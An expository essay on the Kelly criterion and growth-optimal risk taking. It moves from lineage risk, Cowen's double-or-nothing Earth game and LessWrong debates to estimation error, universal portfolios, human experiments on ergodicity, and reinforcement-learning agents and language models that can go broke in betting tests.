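McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, calculate how much more a shared risk matters to a lineage. If a catastrophe kills a fraction p of its members, the resulting deaths slow its growth as much as independent deaths would if there were

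−ln(1 − p)/p

times as many of them. A catastrophe that kills 60% of the lineage once every 20 years causes deaths at an average rate of 3% a year, but it slows growth as much as independent deaths at 4.6% a year. The multiplier rises without limit as p approaches 1, for the same reason that a Kelly bettor never stakes everything.

In another of their examples, everyone has to make a regular journey by car or by plane. Suppose a driver dies on one journey in 1,000, independently of other drivers. The plane crashes on one journey in 10,000 and kills everybody who flew that day. The lineage grows fastest if each member flies 90% of the time and drives the other 10%, so that a crash always leaves some survivors. But a member who does this has a 0.019% chance of dying on each journey, compared with 0.01% if she always flies.

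This shows why persistence isn't by itself a reason to adopt a goal. Natural selection favours the lineage whose members sometimes drive, yet each member nearly doubles her own risk of death by doing so. McNamara and colleagues suggest that an inherited dread of shared disasters may help explain why many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a switch that by one estimate led to 1,595 extra road deaths. They add that avoiding planes makes evolutionary sense only for someone who travels with a large proportion of her close relatives.

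*Evolutionarily Optimal Risk Aversion* treats people's preferences as serving reproductive success. That may explain where a preference came from, but someone who learns this can still care more about her own life, or about strangers, than about how many descendants she leaves. Zhang, Brennan and Lo find the geometric mean much more compelling in biology than in investing, where it is the right objective only for people with log utility.

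A high geometric mean doesn't always help a lineage to persist, either. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. One multiplied by 0.8 or 0.75 in each generation with equal probability, and another by 0.5 or 1.2. Both have a geometric mean of about 0.775 and are bound to die out. But after about 15 generations, the more volatile population was more likely to have survived, because a shrinking population needs lucky generations to survive. Growth is a better guide when extinction is unlikely. Tal and Tran model two lineages competing to outgrow each other, and find that the Kelly strategy is the equilibrium over any number of generations as long as the risk of extinction is low.

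### Double or nothing with the Earth

An altruist might reject both the gambler's concern for her own wealth and the lineage's growth, and want as much good as possible to happen. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away almost all his money, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. Bankman-Fried said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing.

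Bankman-Fried raises some caveats, such as whether people would have settled the second planet anyway, but he does not refuse. Cowen objects that repeated play leads to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried answers that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

Suppose we start with one Earth, and each round has a 51% chance of doubling the number of Earths and a 49% chance of destroying them all. After n rounds, the chance that any Earth is left is 0.51ⁿ, while the expected number of Earths is 1.02ⁿ.

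| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths in that case | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

Bankman-Fried gave the main argument for risk neutrality in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He argued that "more good is more good": a second million dollars improves its owner's life much less than the first, but saving a second life matters as much as saving the first. He thought a donor could give away at least $100 billion before running short of good uses for it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said it would be madness for someone to gamble $10 billion of personal wealth on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

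Peters's concession about sharing strengthens this argument for ordinary donors. Suppose 100 donors with $1 million each put all of it into separate ventures, each with a 20% chance of returning $10 million. Most donors lose everything, but charities can expect $200 million from the group, with only about a 0.2% chance of receiving less than the original $100 million. The people the charities help don't care which donors succeeded. If all 100 donors back the same venture, though, charities have an 80% chance of getting nothing.

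Risk neutrality about lives can be defended even when nobody can spread the risk. Suppose a rescuer can either save 1,000 of 2,000 people in danger, chosen at random, or attempt a plan that has a 51% chance of saving all 2,000 and otherwise saves nobody. Each person has a 50% chance of living under the safe plan and a 51% chance under the risky one, so all of them have reason to prefer the risky plan.

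Cowen's game lacks both of these advantages. Everyone on Earth depends on the same toss, so eight billion people provide no more diversification than one, and there are no other worlds to share their winnings with this one. The game also cuts every living person's chance of survival from 100% to 51%, while all the benefit goes to people who would otherwise never exist. To accept the game, an altruist has to believe that creating a new population is worth as much as keeping the present one alive. This is much more controversial than the claim that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one.

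Repeating the bet also leaves the altruist with no best plan. She can improve on any plan to stop, because adding one more round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. But never stopping is the worst plan, because everything then disappears with probability one. She can avoid this problem by putting an upper limit on how good a world can be, but she then gives up risk neutrality for large stakes.

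A growth criterion rejects the game because the player must stake the whole Earth and cannot limit the bet to 2% of it. It would also reject a game with a 99.9999% chance of doubling the Earth, which may be too cautious. If the world already faces some risk of extinction from other causes, the criterion cannot rank playing against refusing.

Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that he thought there was a less than 10% chance he would end up giving away under $1 billion. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, relays a reporter's account that Judge Lewis Kaplan recalled the game in court and described Bankman-Fried as "a man willing to flip a coin" over the existence of life on Earth. Kaplan added that the customer funds Bankman-Fried had used were not his. Using other people's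 money does not follow from risk neutrality. One bankruptcy also cannot show that his bets had a low expected value.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried said that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful people, and maybe also among the least successful. The arithmetic of repeated bets supports this. If 1,000 people staked everything on ten successive double-or-nothing bets, each with a 51% chance of winning, about one would finish with 1,024 times their starting money and the rest would have nothing.

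### Is Kelly only log utility?

Users of the forum LessWrong argued in 2021 over whether repeated betting gives anyone a reason to avoid such stakes. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argues that the Kelly criterion is about repeated bets. SimonM says people rarely know their own utility function but can know that they want to act in a way they can repeat without risking ruin.

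abramdemski, in *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility*, replies that every argument for Kelly relies on log utility somewhere, with one possible exception. Repetition makes no difference to someone who values every dollar equally. In the coin toss, she stakes everything in every round, however many rounds there are.

Another user, johnswentworth, defended Kelly without assuming log utility. He argues that in a long game, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up ahead of people who bet differently, and that she does about as well as possible at the median or any other fixed percentile. He thinks this lead is why evolved systems should tend to behave like Kelly bettors. The argument doesn't apply to many high-frequency traders, whose opportunities are too small for them to double their bets when their wealth doubles. abramdemski replied that the argument ignores the rare winning streaks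 that supply most of the expected value. Someone may have good reason to ignore those streaks, but should then say that they care about typical outcomes rather than average ones.

A comment on abramdemski's post gives another reason someone might bet as if she had log utility. Breiman had shown that Kelly betting is the fastest way to reach a distant wealth target, so she would bet this way if she only wanted to reach the target quickly.

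abramdemski is right that repetition alone doesn't justify the Kelly criterion. But a concern for median wealth or for speed can justify it over a long game, and neither requires her to value money logarithmically. *A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly*, another reply to abramdemski, traces part of the disagreement to the order in which two limits are taken, since one order favours Kelly and the other favours staking everything.

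Arguments about the long run are also weaker when few rounds remain, as *Local memes against geometric rationality* acknowledges. In a short game, caring about typical outcomes can even be reckless. The median outcome of Cowen's game is two Earths after one round and none after two, so someone who cared only about the median would agree to play one round, though not two.

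## Learning when the odds or the traps are unknown

Kelly's formula requires a bettor to know her chance of winning, which she can usually only estimate. Similarly, an agent among traps may not know which of its actions are fatal. Theorists can guarantee the bettor a lot even if she knows nothing about the odds, but many of these guarantees require that she can divide her money.

### Betting on an estimate

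Suppose a bettor wins 60% of her even-money bets but believes she wins 70%. She stakes 40% of her wealth on each bet instead of 20%, and she expects her wealth to grow by more than 8% a bet. In fact it slowly shrinks. If she starts with $100, her median wealth after 100 bets is $78.

If she had erred by the same amount in the other direction and put her chance of winning at 50%, she would not have bet and would have kept her $100. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly with the size of the error. Someone who puts the chance at 80% stakes 60% of her money each time, and her median result after 100 bets is 2 cents. Someone who puts it at 40% still has her $100, if she can't bet on the other side. Underbetting costs at most the growth she passes up, but overbetting has no such limit, because the number of wins needed to repair one loss rises without bound as the stake approaches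 everything she has.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a formula for growth under mistaken beliefs. If the odds are fair and the bettor stakes the Kelly amount for what she believes, her growth rate is

D(truth, market) − D(truth, belief).

D is the relative entropy, which measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. For a true chance p and an estimate r, it equals p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)]. The true chance here is 60%. Even-money odds imply 50% and the bettor believes 70%, so both are wrong by ten points. But D is 0.0201 for the market and 0.0226 for the bettor, so she slowly loses money. To make a profit, she needs a lower D than the market.

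Grady and colleagues had AI models bet through a simulated season of English football. Every model lost money on average. The best lost 8%, and several went broke in some runs. The bookmaker's margin was about 5%, but the rules allowed penny bets, so a model that made tiny bets could have kept nearly all its money. The models allowed too little for errors in their own estimates. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which date from spring 2026.

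One remedy is to stake less. *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) shows that a bettor who has to estimate her chances should shrink her stakes, and reports that this improved results in simulations and on tennis betting data. For example, suppose a bettor has a 60% chance of winning each of a series of even-money bets, but she rates half of them at 70% and the rest at 50%. Her estimates are right on average. If she follows the full Kelly criterion, she stakes 40% of her wealth on each bet she rates at 70% and nothing on the others, and she slowly loses money. If she stakes 20% instead of 40%, which is half Kelly, her wealth grows by about 1% per bet, averaged over all her bets.

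*Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on LessWrong, uses this argument to defend fractional Kelly. In the comments, abramdemski objects that such a bettor should correct her estimates instead. If the bets she rates at 50% and those she rates at 70% both win 60% of the time, she should rate them all at 60% and stake 20% of her wealth on each. Her wealth then grows by 2% a bet, twice as fast as at half Kelly. After that correction, any remaining uncertainty about the probability doesn't change how much she should stake on a single bet, because her expected log wealth depends only on the average probability. If she thinks her chance of winning is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, she should stake the same 20% as someone who knows it is 60%.

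abramdemski is right about this, but the two remedies often lead to the same stake. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) recommends staking a fraction s²/(s² + τ²) of the Kelly amount, where s² is the variance of the true edges among the bets on offer and τ² is the variance of the errors in estimating them. A Bayesian would shrink her estimated edge by exactly this factor. If the two variances are equal, half Kelly on the raw estimate is full Kelly on the corrected one. Market odds can supply the correction too. A bettor who believes 70% at even money, and thinks the market knows as much as she does but knows different things, should settle on 60%. That halves her stake.

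Someone may also doubt her corrected estimate. Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, studies an investor who treats every model within some distance of her own as plausible, and who maximises her growth under the worst of them. In the standard model of smoothly moving prices, she invests the Kelly amount multiplied by

1 − z/t.

Here t is the average extra return on shares divided by its standard error, and z is the number of standard errors she allows for doubt. With a century of American returns, t is about 4.5. If she allows for a 95% confidence interval, she invests about 57% of the Kelly amount. With the same average returns but only 25 years of data, she would invest about 14% of it, and with less than 19 years she would hold no shares. She can be this cautious because she can keep her money in a safe asset while she waits for more data.

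### Splitting money among strategies

A bettor can also avoid choosing an estimate. She divides her money equally among N strategies, each with its own account, and never moves money between accounts. Suppose strategy i multiplies its money by Wᵢ over T rounds. Her total wealth has then been multiplied by

W = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_N)/N ≥ W_best/N,

because no account can fall below zero. In logarithms,

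ln W ≥ ln W_best − ln N.

As Blum and Kalai point out in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, she always has at least 1/N as much as if she had picked the best strategy at the start. Her log wealth therefore falls short by at most ln N, which reduces her growth rate over T rounds by at most (ln N)/T per round, and this tends to zero as T grows. The bound doesn't depend on probabilities, so it would hold even if an opponent who knew all her strategies chose the outcomes.

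A gambler who doesn't know her chance of winning might split her money equally among ten accounts that stake 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of their balance on each bet. If her true chance is 60%, the account that stakes 20% typically grows tenfold in about 114 bets, which makes up for starting with only a tenth of her money. With 1,000 accounts, she could need thousandfold growth to make up for the split, but that would take only about 343 bets.

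The same idea can protect an investor whose model of prices is wrong. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) combines two Kelly portfolios, one with options and one without, in a simple market where a share price can only rise or fall by a fixed factor. The two portfolios grow equally fast if the investor's estimates are right, but either may do better if the estimates are wrong. A suitable mix of the two is robust to the error in the long run.

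Splitting money between hypotheses is closely related to Bayesian updating. Suppose a bettor thinks a coin lands heads either 70% or 50% of the time, and puts $50 in an account for each hypothesis. At even money, the Kelly criterion has her stake 40% of the first account on heads and none of the second. If the coin lands heads, the accounts hold $70 and $50, so the first holds 58% of her money. Bayes's rule also raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 58%. The two match because Kelly betting multiplies each account by the outcome's probability under its hypothesis, divided by the probability the odds implied.

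Her total stake also matches abramdemski's advice. Before the toss, she stakes $20 of her $100, which is the Kelly stake for a 60% chance, the average of her two hypotheses. After the toss, she stakes 40% of $70, or $28 of her $120. This is 23.3%, the Kelly stake for her new average of 61.7%.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses this link to compare forecasters who change their minds during a game, without waiting for the final score. Bob and Alice start with $50 each. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance and Alice gives it 50%, so they bet with each other at odds that imply 65%. When Bob lowers his forecast to 50% after the first quarter, the bet he bought at 65% loses value and his holdings are worth $45. Beuoy interprets this as a fall from 50% to 45% in the probability that Bob's model is correct.

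### Cover's universal portfolio

In *Universal Portfolios* (1991), Thomas Cover extended the method to infinitely many strategies. Each strategy keeps a fixed mix of assets, such as half in one share and half in another, by buying and selling at the end of every period.

Blum and Kalai illustrate why a fixed mix can be worth having. One asset never changes in price, and the other alternately halves and doubles. An investor who holds only one of them can at most double her money. If she rebalances each period to keep half her wealth in each, her wealth is multiplied by ¾ when the price halves and by 1½ when it doubles, a gain of 12.5% every two periods. After 100 periods, she has turned $100 into about $36,100.

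An investor would need to know the market in advance to choose the best mix of investments. Cover's investor instead holds the average of all possible mixes, weighted by how well each has done so far. This gives the same result as dividing her money equally among managers, one for each mix, and pooling their final holdings. In Blum and Kalai's market, she would turn $100 into about $13,500, or 37% of what the best mix earns.

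With two assets, the universal portfolio keeps at least 1/(T + 1) of the best fixed mix's wealth after T periods, whatever prices do. To prove this, Blum and Kalai consider managers who invest a part 1 − α of their money exactly as the best mix does, and the rest in any other way. In each period, their money grows by at least 1 − α times the best mix's factor, so after T periods they have at least (1 − α)^T of its wealth. They make up a share α of all managers. If we set (1 − α)^T equal to x, then at least 1 − x^(1/T) of the managers finish with at least a share x of the best wealth. The average share is therefore at least

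∫₀¹ (1 − x^(1/T)) dx = 1 − T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1).

In the example, this guarantees about $357, far less than the $13,500 she would actually have. With m assets, the guaranteed share is 1/(T + 1)^(m−1).

Her loss in log wealth is no longer fixed, but with two assets it is at most ln(T + 1), which grows slowly enough that the loss per period still tends to zero. Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) report in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* that no method can improve on this logarithmic order when an adversary chooses the data.

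The guarantee also depends on a modest standard of comparison. Blum and Kalai describe a market in which one of two shares loses nearly all its value in each period while the other stays the same. If chance decides which one crashes, an investor who can't see ahead loses about half her money per period on average, whatever she does. No learner can guarantee to keep up with a strategy that chooses in hindsight when to rebalance, because that strategy would beat the investor by a factor that grows exponentially.

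### An agent that cannot be divided

Blum and Kalai note that dividing money among several shares gives the same expected wealth as putting it all on one of them at random. But the two choices differ greatly for someone who has to live with the result. Suppose a bettor with $100 faces ten doors. Money sent through one of them grows by 2% a round forever, and money sent through any other disappears. If she sends $10 through each door, she is certain to have $10 left, and after 117 rounds she has more than $100 again.

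An agent that has to walk through a door itself can choose only one. It has a 10% chance of keeping everything and a 90% chance of losing everything for good. On average, such agents keep as much as the bettor does, but log wealth changes by about −2.3 for the bettor and by minus infinity for nine agents in ten. The agent can divide its belief among ten hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but it still has to act on one of them.

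The universal portfolio's guarantee is also too weak to be useful for survival. Suppose the factors in the product are an agent's chances of surviving each round instead of a bettor's returns. A shortfall of ln(T + 1) in the logarithm of the product would then allow the agent's overall chance of survival to fall to 1/(T + 1) of the reference policy's, or one thousandth after 999 rounds. A bettor can tolerate this loss because her wealth may grow exponentially, but a chance of survival can never rise, so the agent never makes up the lost factor. Plaut and colleagues note that the usual bounds for products of payoffs also assume that the agent sees its payoff in every round.

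A mistaken bettor also learns from her losses. After about 100 bets, the results seen by the bettor who believed her chance of winning was 70% will typically favour 60% over 70% by ten to one, and her median loss will be about 22% of her starting money. By contrast, an agent may get no evidence of a trap until it is inside one.

Some traps are more like bets, because the agent or its owner can risk only part of what it has. A company entering an unfamiliar market can set up a subsidiary and lose no more than the capital it puts in, unless it has also guaranteed the subsidiary's debts.

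Small trials can be much cheaper than an equal split. If the bettor sends $1 through each of the ten doors, she loses $9, finds the good door and sends her other $90 through it. This works only if the door is still open and a small stake has the same result as a large one. A doctor can start a patient on a low dose because the harm from a drug usually rises with the dose. But a laboratory can't safely release a little of a virus to test whether it will spread, because even a little could start an epidemic.

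Someone who owns 1,000 robots can send one down each of ten unexplored corridors. If nine are wrecked, she has lost 0.9% of her fleet and knows which corridor is safe. Her fleet is divisible wealth, even though each wreck is the total loss of one robot. She loses this advantage if a single fire can destroy the whole fleet, and a single machine that has to make one irreversible choice doesn't have it at all.

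A growth criterion helps an owner decide how much to risk when she can divide her stake. Suppose nine doors in ten pay a 50% profit, the tenth takes the whole stake, and she can't tell them apart. The Kelly stake on a door is then 70% of her wealth. An agent that has to stake itself can only risk everything or nothing. Under the criterion it should stay outside, and if it has to enter, all ten doors score minus infinity. The criterion doesn't help the owner or the agent find the fatal door. They need other evidence, such as a mentor's advice, a warning sign or the wreck of an earlier robot.

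## Experiments with people and with trained agents

Ergodicity economics predicts that the same person's apparent risk aversion η should be 0 when her gains and losses add up and 1 when they compound. This prediction is precise enough to test, although Toda calls the theory unfalsifiable.

### The same people under two kinds of dynamics

Skjold and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen and published the results in July 2026. They registered their design and analysis before collecting data. Each of the 58 participants played an additive session and a multiplicative session in random order, and nobody told them how the two differed.

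A participant started each session with 1,000 points and learned how nine abstract images affected her wealth. In the additive session, each image added or removed a fixed number of points, from a loss of 407 to a gain of 440.5. In the multiplicative session, each image multiplied her wealth by a fixed factor between 0.427 and 2.164. After seeing each image about 15 times, she made 160 choices, each between two pairs of images. A fair coin flip then determined which image of the chosen pair changed her wealth. She had 2.2 seconds to make each choice, and if she was too slow she got the worst image.

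In every choice, one pair contained both the best and the worst of the four images. For example, a participant with 1,000 points in the multiplicative session might choose between a pair that leaves her with 2,164 or 583 points and a pair that leaves her with 1,446 or 1,006. The first pair has the higher average, 1,374 points against 1,226. But if she faced the same choice repeatedly, her wealth would typically grow by about 12% a round with the first pair and 21% with the second.

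Skjold and colleagues estimated η from these choices. The most likely value for the group was 0.10 in the additive session (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative one (0.66 to 1.46). All 58 participants had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. Those who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other too (a correlation of 0.44).

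The unanimous result is a little less striking than it sounds, because Skjold and colleagues reduced noise by estimating everyone's η jointly, which pulls each person's value towards the group average. A participant whose own choices showed no change could still get a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. Pooling also shrinks the differences between people, and the test measures the effect relative to those differences, so the Bayes factor of more than 10⁴³ probably overstates the evidence. The shift is still visible when each person's η is estimated separately.

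The growth model fitted the choices far better than a model in which each person has one η for both sessions. Skjold and colleagues call the second model "a specific interpretation of expected utility theory". The interpretation is narrow because it treats each choice as if no others will follow. Suppose a participant has log utility for her final score, holds 1,000 points and expects to win another 3,000 later in the additive session. Losing 400 points now would lower her final score by only 10%. In the multiplicative session, losing 40% of her points now would lower her final score by 40%, however many rounds are left. So if she plans ahead, she will be more cautious when wealth compounds, even though her utility function is the same in both sessions.

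Such a planner should grow more cautious towards the end of the additive session, when she has fewer winnings still to come. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift between sessions in both halves of the choices, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they did not compare the growth model with a model of such a planner.

Their experiment was a larger version of one in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021), in which 18 people made 312 choices in a brain scanner under each kind of dynamics, on separate days. The most likely values of η were 0.15 and 1.15, and η rose by 1.00 on average, as predicted. The growth model also did better than prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses separately and give losses more weight.

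A count of choices also supports the shift. Linear and log utility favor different gambles in 25 of the 312 choices. In those, participants took the gamble favored by log utility 72% of the time when wealth compounded and 49% of the time when it did not. They were clearly more cautious under multiplicative dynamics, but under additive dynamics they showed no preference for the gamble favored by linear utility, even though it was the better one for growth.

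Critics pointed to several features of this design. Meder and colleagues hid the outcomes, so participants had to guess how rich they were, and only ten choices a day affected their pay. In the learning phase, the experimenters kept wealth between 0 and 5,000 kroner by discarding random sequences that broke these limits. This removed more lucky runs from the multiplicative session and more unlucky runs from the additive one. Skjold and colleagues showed participants their wealth, applied every choice immediately and dropped the limits in the learning phase. The shift remained, so none of these features can be the whole explanation. Doctor, Wakker and Wang's objection that the analysis ignored planning over several rounds applies to both experiments.

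Neither experiment included ruin. Participants could not lose their own money, and every factor in the multiplicative sessions was above zero. In the newer additive session, a participant with no points could keep playing on the same terms, and the analysis excluded any choice that could have taken her below zero. Skjold and colleagues suspect that participants were slightly more cautious than predicted in this session because having nothing is more serious in ordinary life.

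### Time pressure and a biased coin

In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) showed economics students the actual numbers and did not estimate a utility function. Except in a few attention checks, both bets in each choice had the same expected value, but one was riskier. Under additive dynamics, the two bets have the same long-run growth, so a growth criterion ranks them equally. Under multiplicative dynamics, the safer bet grows faster. For example, factors of 1.3 and 0.7 have the same average as factors of 1.1 and 0.9, but repeated play shrinks wealth by about 4.6% a round with the first pair and 0.5% with the second.

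The analysis included 81 students, who each made 40 choices under additive dynamics and 40 under multiplicative dynamics. Some saw a clock counting up beside the bets, which was meant to make them answer more intuitively. Under additive dynamics, the clock made no difference to how often students took the safer bet. Under multiplicative dynamics, students with a clock took the safer bet more often than those without, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00007).

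Skjold and colleagues summarise this as a rise in risk aversion that appeared only under time pressure, but the experiment did not measure that. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared timed with untimed students within each setting, because they thought risk was hard to compare between settings. The time pressure was also mild. The clock set no deadline, and the median total time was 579 seconds with it and 694 seconds without. The students had learned about expected values in their courses, so those who felt less hurried may have worked out that the two bets had equal averages and seen no reason to prefer the safer one. Only the six students with the highest final capital won prizes, which gave everyone a reason to take extra risk.

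A 2017 experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey comes closer to actual ruin. Participants bet repeatedly on a biased coin and chose how much of their money to stake each time. According to Skjold and colleagues, the average stake was about 15%, while wealth would have grown fastest at 20%, the Kelly fraction for an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time.

A player who staked exactly 15% on such a coin every time would get about 94% of the maximum growth rate. But the stakes varied widely between players and from one bet to the next, and an average can hide a high risk of ruin. Suppose a player stakes 10% of her money on each of nineteen bets and everything on the twentieth. Her average stake is 14.5%, but she has a 40% chance of going broke on the last bet. To find out whether people avoid ruin, an experimenter needs to look at their largest stakes. Haghani and Dewey also used only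 multiplicative dynamics, so their experiment can't show whether people adjust when the dynamics change.

### Agents trained on growth

Researchers have also tried to train agents to take the growth of their wealth into account. They have mostly used Peters's coin toss, which multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6, and let the agent choose what fraction of its wealth to stake in each round.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that makes actions more likely if they have led to high rewards. They then trained two more agents with the same algorithm but different rewards. After each round, one received the change in its log wealth and the other the change in a transformation of wealth that a program had learned from data. Each agent started with $100 and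 played 1,000 rounds, and the table gives the results of 100 such runs.

| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | $0.00025 | $115 |
| Change in log wealth | $5,645 | $15,883 |
| Change in learned transformation | $17,517 | $956,884 |

The standard agent usually lost almost everything, and the other two usually made a large profit. Neither of those two reached the median of about $49,800 that a player would get by always staking 25%, the Kelly fraction. The agent trained on log wealth did about as well as a player who always stakes 10%, which would give a median of about $5,400 and an average of about $14,700. Some agents trained on transformed rewards got stuck staking nothing.

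The averages in the table are much less reliable than the medians. At the Kelly stake, expected wealth after 1,000 rounds is about $25 million, but most of that comes from runs so lucky that a sample of 100 would rarely include one. When Baumann and colleagues ran the standard agent a million times, its average rose from $115 to about $48,000, more than the log-wealth agent averaged in its 100 runs. The standard agent had learned to seek a high average, which its reward favored, and rare winning streaks in training had led it to stake too much to do well in a typical run.

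An expected-utility theorist could describe the second agent as an ordinary one with log utility. The third is more interesting because it didn't need to be told that wealth compounds. The program records the agent's total reward R during a run and estimates the typical size, b(R), of the next change at each level of R. It then uses this estimate in Peters and Adamou's rule to find a transformation h with slope 1/b(R). In the coin toss, the changes are proportional to R, so h is close to a logarithm. The method makes the fluctuations equal in size, but it doesn't check Peters and Adamou's other condition, which concerns the average drift.

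Baumann and colleagues also tried an exponential transformation that is common in research on risk-averse agents. Agents trained with it always bet nothing, which avoided losses but gave up all the possible growth.

They then ran two standard control tests. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In reacher, it moves the tip of a jointed arm to a target. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that updates the policy only after a whole episode, then doubled the length of the pole and lengthened one link of the arm from 1 to 1.5 for testing. Over five runs, the modified algorithm did slightly better than the standard one with the longer pole, where the highest possible score was 200. With the longer arm, the modified algorithm still reached the target, while the standard one scored close to the minimum.

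The cart-pole result is hard to attribute to ergodicity. The agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, so each change in its total is the same size. A transformation learned from such data should be linear, which would leave the agent's preferences unchanged. The small improvement may have come from chance or from a side effect of rescaling the rewards. The reacher result is stronger, but it shows that the agent coped with an unfamiliar arm, which is a different problem from compounding.

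### A growth term and repeated rounds

The learned transformation needs a whole run of rewards before the agent can use it. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, instead add growth directly to the usual objective. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) · (expected discounted reward) + λ · (time-average growth rate),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

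The agent has to estimate the growth rate from its own rewards. Sheng and Baumann show that a geometric mean does this correctly when rewards compound in a standard way. Real rewards can be negative, though, and a geometric mean can't handle that. They therefore add up the last N rewards to get a sum S, take the Nth root of its size, and restore the sign:

G = sign(S) · |S|^(1/N).

This "modified geometric mean" differs from a true geometric mean. With N = 2, rewards of 9 and 0 give G = 3, while rewards of 3 and 3 give G = 2.45. A true geometric mean would be 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the two measures rank the cases in opposite order. For a given N, a higher total reward always gives a higher G. The estimate therefore compresses large rewards, but a single zero does not reduce it to zero. A true geometric mean is sensitive to ruin because a single zero does.

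Sheng and Baumann tested the method on cart-pole with N = 5 and on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, with N = 2. They compared it with the same algorithm at λ = 0 over 100 episodes. Every positive λ they tried did better in Lunar Lander, and most did in cart-pole. The median and the average both improved. The growth term may mainly have helped the agent learn, since the average should have fallen if the agent had been giving up a high average for better typical results.

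The third method changes the training but not the reward. In their 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that repeatedly chooses between multiplying its wealth by a safe factor and by a risky one. If the agent trains on single rounds, it learns to take the risk whenever the risky factor has the higher expected value. With the third method, each training episode contains many rounds of the same choice, and the agent carries its wealth from one round to the next.

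In a version of Peters's coin game, the safe option leaves wealth unchanged, and the risky one multiplies it by 1.5 or, with probability p, by 0.6. The risky option has the higher expected value when p is below 55.6%, but the higher growth rate only when p is below 44.3%. With a fair coin, p is 50%, so an agent trained on single rounds would take the risky option, and an agent that had learned to maximise growth would refuse it. Baumann and colleagues report that training over repeated rounds moves the value of p at which the agent switches options from 55.6% towards 44.3%.

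Repetition alone does not change which option has the higher expected final wealth, so the agent's caution needs explaining. It arises partly because the agent learns from a limited number of episodes. As the episodes get longer, the winning streaks that keep the expected value high become too rare to appear in training, and the agent mostly sees typical results. Its caution therefore depends partly on how much it has trained. The standard PPO agent, by contrast, happened to meet some of these rare streaks and learned to stake too much. A designer who wants an agent to maximise growth would do better to write that into the objective than to rely on which streaks turn up in training.

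### Whether the agents faced traps

The coin toss has no trap, so the experiments with it show only that a reward based on growth can stop an agent from overbetting when its winnings compound.

Cart-pole does have an absorbing state, since the episode ends when the pole falls. But ordinary expected reward already accounts for this. An agent with a 1% chance of dropping the pole at each step would average about 86 points out of a possible 200, so it can raise its expected reward by dropping the pole less often. The agent also starts each episode with a new pole, so it can learn from thousands of falls. Lunar Lander also starts again after a crash.

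Sheng and Baumann's theory rules out traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. The learned transformation would leave the delivery robot's objective unchanged. It depends only on the robot's total reward, and the robot gets the same reward for a trip whether it has 100 points or 10,000, so the transformation would be linear. If someone destroyed the robot, its total would stop changing, so b(R) would be zero and the formula for the slope would no longer work.

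Baumann and colleagues introduce their review with the delivery robot, but they do not test any of the three methods on it there. They say that researchers have applied the methods only to relatively simple environments, and that a better transformation should probably vary with the agent's state and actions. A useful test would compare a growth-trained robot with one that maximises expected reward over a long horizon. The long-horizon robot already avoids the crowd, so a comparison with a short-sighted robot would overstate the benefit of the growth criterion.

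### Language models that can go broke

Language models have faced ruin more directly in experiments that stop a model when it runs out of money. In the football-betting test by Grady and colleagues, the score for each matchday is the change in the model's log wealth, so a run that ends with no money has a total score of minus infinity. Five models were told to maximise long-run growth, and each bet through the season five times. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money, and three made a profit.

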